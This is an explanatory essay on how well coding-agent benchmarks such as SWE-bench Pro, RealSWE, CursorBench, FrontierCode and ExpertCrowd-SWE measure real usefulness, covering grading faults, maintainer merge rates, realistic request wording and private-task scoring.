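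Faros AI's experiment shows how much information a pass-or-fail result can leave out. Faros AI had an LLM judge score 509 solutions to about 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. Of these, 152 failed the hidden tests but scored above the average for solutions that passed. An LLM analyst classified 23% of these cases as valid solutions with a different design and 47% as near misses, such as a correct fix with a broken import. About a fifth were the judge's mistakes. To decide whether the tests or the judge was at fault, Faros AI also scored the official fix against the same criteria. If the official fix does badly, the criteria are probably wrong. Anyone with a private benchmark can run the same check with their own accepted solution.

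### Passing the tests and being good enough to merge

Even sound tests leave out much of what a project's maintainers care about. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two open-source projects and reported the results in its August 2025 *Research Update*. The model passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's researchers then read 15 of the model's code changes and found that none was ready to merge.

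Four of those 15 had passed all the tests. METR estimated that these four needed an average of 26 more minutes of human work each, while the original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. The sample was tiny, the model is long out of date, and METR's own staff made the judgements.

In a March 2026 study, four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The changes came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged, and nobody told them which changes came from people.

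They accepted only 68% of the human changes. Maintainers disagree with one another, and standards shift over time, so some good work fails any given review. If a model's changes had an acceptance rate of 68%, it would be doing as well as the people whose work the projects had merged, and a raw score would make it look much worse than that. The researchers therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human rate:

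adjusted score = share of the model's changes accepted / 0.68

A model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the models' scores on the hidden tests (standard error 2.7 points). Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the average difference would have been 35 points.

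The adjustment is reasonable but imprecise. It assumes that maintainers turn down good AI work as often as good human work. The human acceptance rate is based on only 47 changes, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and the adjusted score of 50% could be as low as 43% or as high as 63%. The study's published margins of error do not include this uncertainty.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 AI-written changes, from 27 tasks, that had failed the hidden tests. The tests had rejected a change that a maintainer would accept in only one task. In OpenAI's audit, by contrast, tests often rejected correct solutions. The results may differ because OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that a model kept failing, and because a change can work correctly and still be too messy to merge.

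The result shows that a resolve rate of 60% did not mean that a project could use 60% of the work. The models may still have been capable of writing acceptable code, because the agents had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor would revise the code after a review.

An engineer who grades agents by whether she would accept their changes avoids this problem, but she seldom knows how consistent her grading is. To check, she could ask a colleague to grade an unlabeled mix of agents' changes and older human changes that the team accepted. If the colleague rejects a third of the human changes, a 60% acceptance rate for an agent is rather good.

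### Artificial and natural vagueness

People who publish benchmarks have a good reason to remove vagueness, since it makes the grading unfair. SWE-bench Pro adds a list of requirements to many tasks so that agents know what the tests expect. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* shows one such request, which runs to 6,008 characters and mentions about 39 code symbols. Few people would type that into a coding agent. Researchers who want to study clarifying questions have to take details back out, as Pu and colleagues did.

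Snorkel AI tries to keep its public requests short and natural. An agent writes tests that adapt to each submitted solution, so a different function name shouldn't cause a failure. This makes the grading more flexible but less predictable. Luu could regrade the solutions himself, so he could measure how unstable the benchmark's verdicts on taste were.

*RealSWE*, the benchmark of realistic requests described earlier, has the best evidence on how real requests differ from benchmark ones. It used GPT-5.4 to label the information in 718 opening requests from SWE-chat and in 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. In 88% of the real requests, people stated only the problem, sometimes with minor extras such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions gave so little information. The real requests were also mostly casual in style (87%), while the benchmark descriptions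 were mostly formal (94%).

The real requests averaged 1,427 characters, not far below the 1,672 to 2,776 of the published benchmarks, but they lacked certain kinds of information. Only 5% stated the desired behaviour for a bug fix or the motivation for a new feature.

The researchers then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match the real mixture and ran seven models on both versions. The table gives the percentage of tasks resolved.

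| Model | Original description | Realistic request | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 | 45.9 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 | 43.5 | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 | 41.6 | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 44.0 | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 | 40.7 | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 | 30.1 | −4.0 |

The average fall was 6.4 points, with falls of about 9 points for bug fixes and 4 for new features. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, but the models around it were so close that chance could explain the change. Leaving out the desired behaviour matters much more than casual wording, which made little difference on its own. An engineer therefore needn't worry if her benchmark requests are tidier than her usual ones.

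A fall of 6.4 points is small compared with the falls in most of the clarification studies. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed details from SWE-bench Verified issues, their agent's success rate nearly halved. The studies used different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that deliberate deletions lower success rates more than the omissions in ordinary requests do. Researchers choose deletions that will make a task fail, because they need missing information that a question can recover. People who write real requests leave out whatever they don't think of, and much of that is in the code or doesn't matter.

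*RealSWE* is partly artificial too. Its requests are GitHub issues reworked with information removed, but the hidden tests stayed the same, so some failures may come from tests that had become unfair. It also used only the first message of each conversation, and a request that looks incomplete may just be the first of several.

For *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Titov (2026) collected 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used agents in JetBrains code editors. A third had at least three messages from the user. In these longer sessions, people switched between asking about the code, planning, reviewing and requesting changes. Three public collections of long sessions showed very different patterns, so Titov concludes that no single pattern is realistic for everyone and that a benchmark should name the use it is meant to represent. In a trial on 700 SWE-bench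 Pro tasks, giving the agent its work in several steps roughly doubled the cost without reliably changing the resolve rate.

None of these studies let agents ask questions about both natural and artificially shortened requests, so they can't show whether a model that asks good questions when a sentence has been deleted will also do so when an engineer has forgotten to include a detail. An engineer who saved her original requests has the right material for that comparison, even if it's only a few dozen examples.

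### Private tasks with public scores

Several companies keep their tasks private but publish the scores. SWE-bench Pro has a public part, a part that its owners hold back to check for overfitting, and a part taken from private company code. In early results from Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5 resolved 23.1% of the public tasks but only 14.9% of those from company code, and Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 17.8%. The models may have remembered some of the public projects, or the company code may have been harder, but outsiders can't tell which because they can't see that code.

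CursorBench comes closest to testing naturally vague requests, since Cursor takes ambiguous tasks from its users' real sessions. Outsiders can see each model's score, cost, tokens and number of steps, but *RealSWE* objects that nobody else can use or inspect the tasks. In version 3.1, Claude Fable 5 scored a record 72.9% at $18.02 per task, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 63.8% at $7.59, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, scored 63.2% at $0.55. Cursor benefits from results that make its model look like a bargain. The figures may be accurate, but Cursor selected the tasks, the grading and the harness, so an engineer should confirm the result on her own work before switching.

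Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark that has almost the same name as *RealSWE* but is unrelated. It has ten tasks from private codebases that Specific Labs licensed from companies. Eight combinations of model and harness attempted each task eight times, 640 runs in total. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts, GPT-6 Astra in Codex in 33.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, in last place, in 16.2%.

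One of the ten requests is public. It describes a billing service that is issuing invoices without tax, and explains in ordinary prose that some businesses maintain their own rate, some use an outside tax authority and some collect no tax. The agent must find out how the code represents each case. Specific Labs requires everything its graders check to be stated or reasonably discoverable, which is the fairness rule suggested earlier for private tasks. But outsiders can't verify that the other nine tasks follow it. The company also has an interest in showing that licensed code makes a better test than public code.

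By the formula given earlier, ten tasks with eight runs each can reliably detect differences of about 31 points or more on similar work. First and last place are only 23 points apart, so the 640 runs can't reliably show that even these two would differ on similar work.

FrontierCode goes further than the others in grading what the request leaves out. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task, using projects they maintain. Some of their criteria are blocking, so a solution that fails one scores zero. The "thoroughness" criteria cover things an agent should infer from the request and the code. For example, if a request describes a bug in one part of the program and a neighbouring part has the same bug, a thorough agent will fix both.

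Cognition wants agents to allow for the user's blind spots and to work without repeated corrections or clarifications. FrontierCode therefore tests how well an agent infers and investigates, and gives no credit to an agent that would have asked a sensible question. The benchmark suits an engineer who hands over a task and leaves, but it provides little evidence of how well an agent asks questions.

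Cognition appears to have checked its tasks carefully. In 80% of them, its reference solution differs from the change the project had merged, and one of its automated audits found a security hole in a project's own code. Outsiders mostly have to rely on Cognition's own account of this. Its *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that the first version's false positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's, which is less impressive now that OpenAI has found many faults in SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels version 1.1 "Not enough info".

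Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and gains if buyers value the qualities its benchmark measures. But the new version does not obviously favor the company, since SWE-2, apparently Cognition's own model, fell from third of eight on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0.

A benchmark's owner can also release some tasks and hold back the rest. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents 100 tasks written by practising engineers and releases 24 of them, with their graders and results. Outsiders can check that sample for faults. If a later model's gain over earlier models is much larger on the 24 released tasks than on the 76 hidden ones, contamination is a likely cause. Before accepting a task, Pigott confirmed that the reference solution got full marks and that both the untouched project and a change with no effect got zero. Nearly half of the tasks also include deliberately lazy or misleading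 solutions and valid alternatives, which the grader has to classify correctly. Most of these checks would take an engineer only a few minutes per task.

The table compares percentage scores on the three newest of these benchmarks. A dash means the published results do not include the model.

| Model | Real-SWE | ExpertCrowd-SWE | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 67.3 | 45.5 |
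| GPT-6 Astra | 33.8 | 63.7 | 42.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 38.8 | 46.5 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31.2 | 40.0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | 32–34 | 19.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.8 | 32–34 | – |

Two of the benchmarks put Claude Opus 5.5 slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra, although Pigott found no statistically significant difference between the two models. But GPT-6 Astra is 17 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on ExpertCrowd-SWE and 5 points behind it on Real-SWE. A reader who saw only one of these two results would not know that they conflict. The conflict could be because the harnesses differ, because Real-SWE has only ten tasks, or because Pigott selected tasks that current models found difficult.

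### Choosing the benchmark to suit the question

An engineer choosing a tool should give most weight to her own tasks. She can use published scores to narrow the field to three or four agents, but not to find out which one can handle her codebase and her habit of leaving out details. Her tasks may well be as faulty as those in SWE-bench Pro, but she knows what she meant, so if she reads the failures, she can usually tell within minutes whether the agent or the test was at fault.

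A company that wants to know which model is better in general needs published benchmarks, preferably several by different owners. It can give more weight to benchmarks that use original tasks, grade observable behaviour and run each agent more than once. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE has original tasks and hand-written checks of what the program does, and it runs each configuration on the full set four times. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, would also require every leaderboard to have an audit trail that includes the results of any audit, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked answers and a second score on the cleaner tasks. By that standard, a benchmark with a full list of its faults may be more useful than one whose owner only says the tasks are good.

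A scientific claim about clarifying questions needs more evidence than either type of benchmark usually provides. If an engineer reports that a model hardly ever asks about business rules, other people would need to see the requests, the gap list, the answers the model could have received and the transcripts, because the result could come from an unfair task or a harness that discourages questions. They would also need to repeat the test in another codebase. Published studies such as *Ambig-SWE* allow much of this checking, but they mostly use requests that a language model shortened.

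The engineer can't publish her employer's code, but she could rebuild a few of her tasks as small, self-contained programs, as Khallad did with his bugs. She would keep the original wording of the requests. If the model overlooks the same kind of gap in the rebuilt tasks, she can release them so others can test her claim. She should then remove them from her own benchmark, since future models may train on them.
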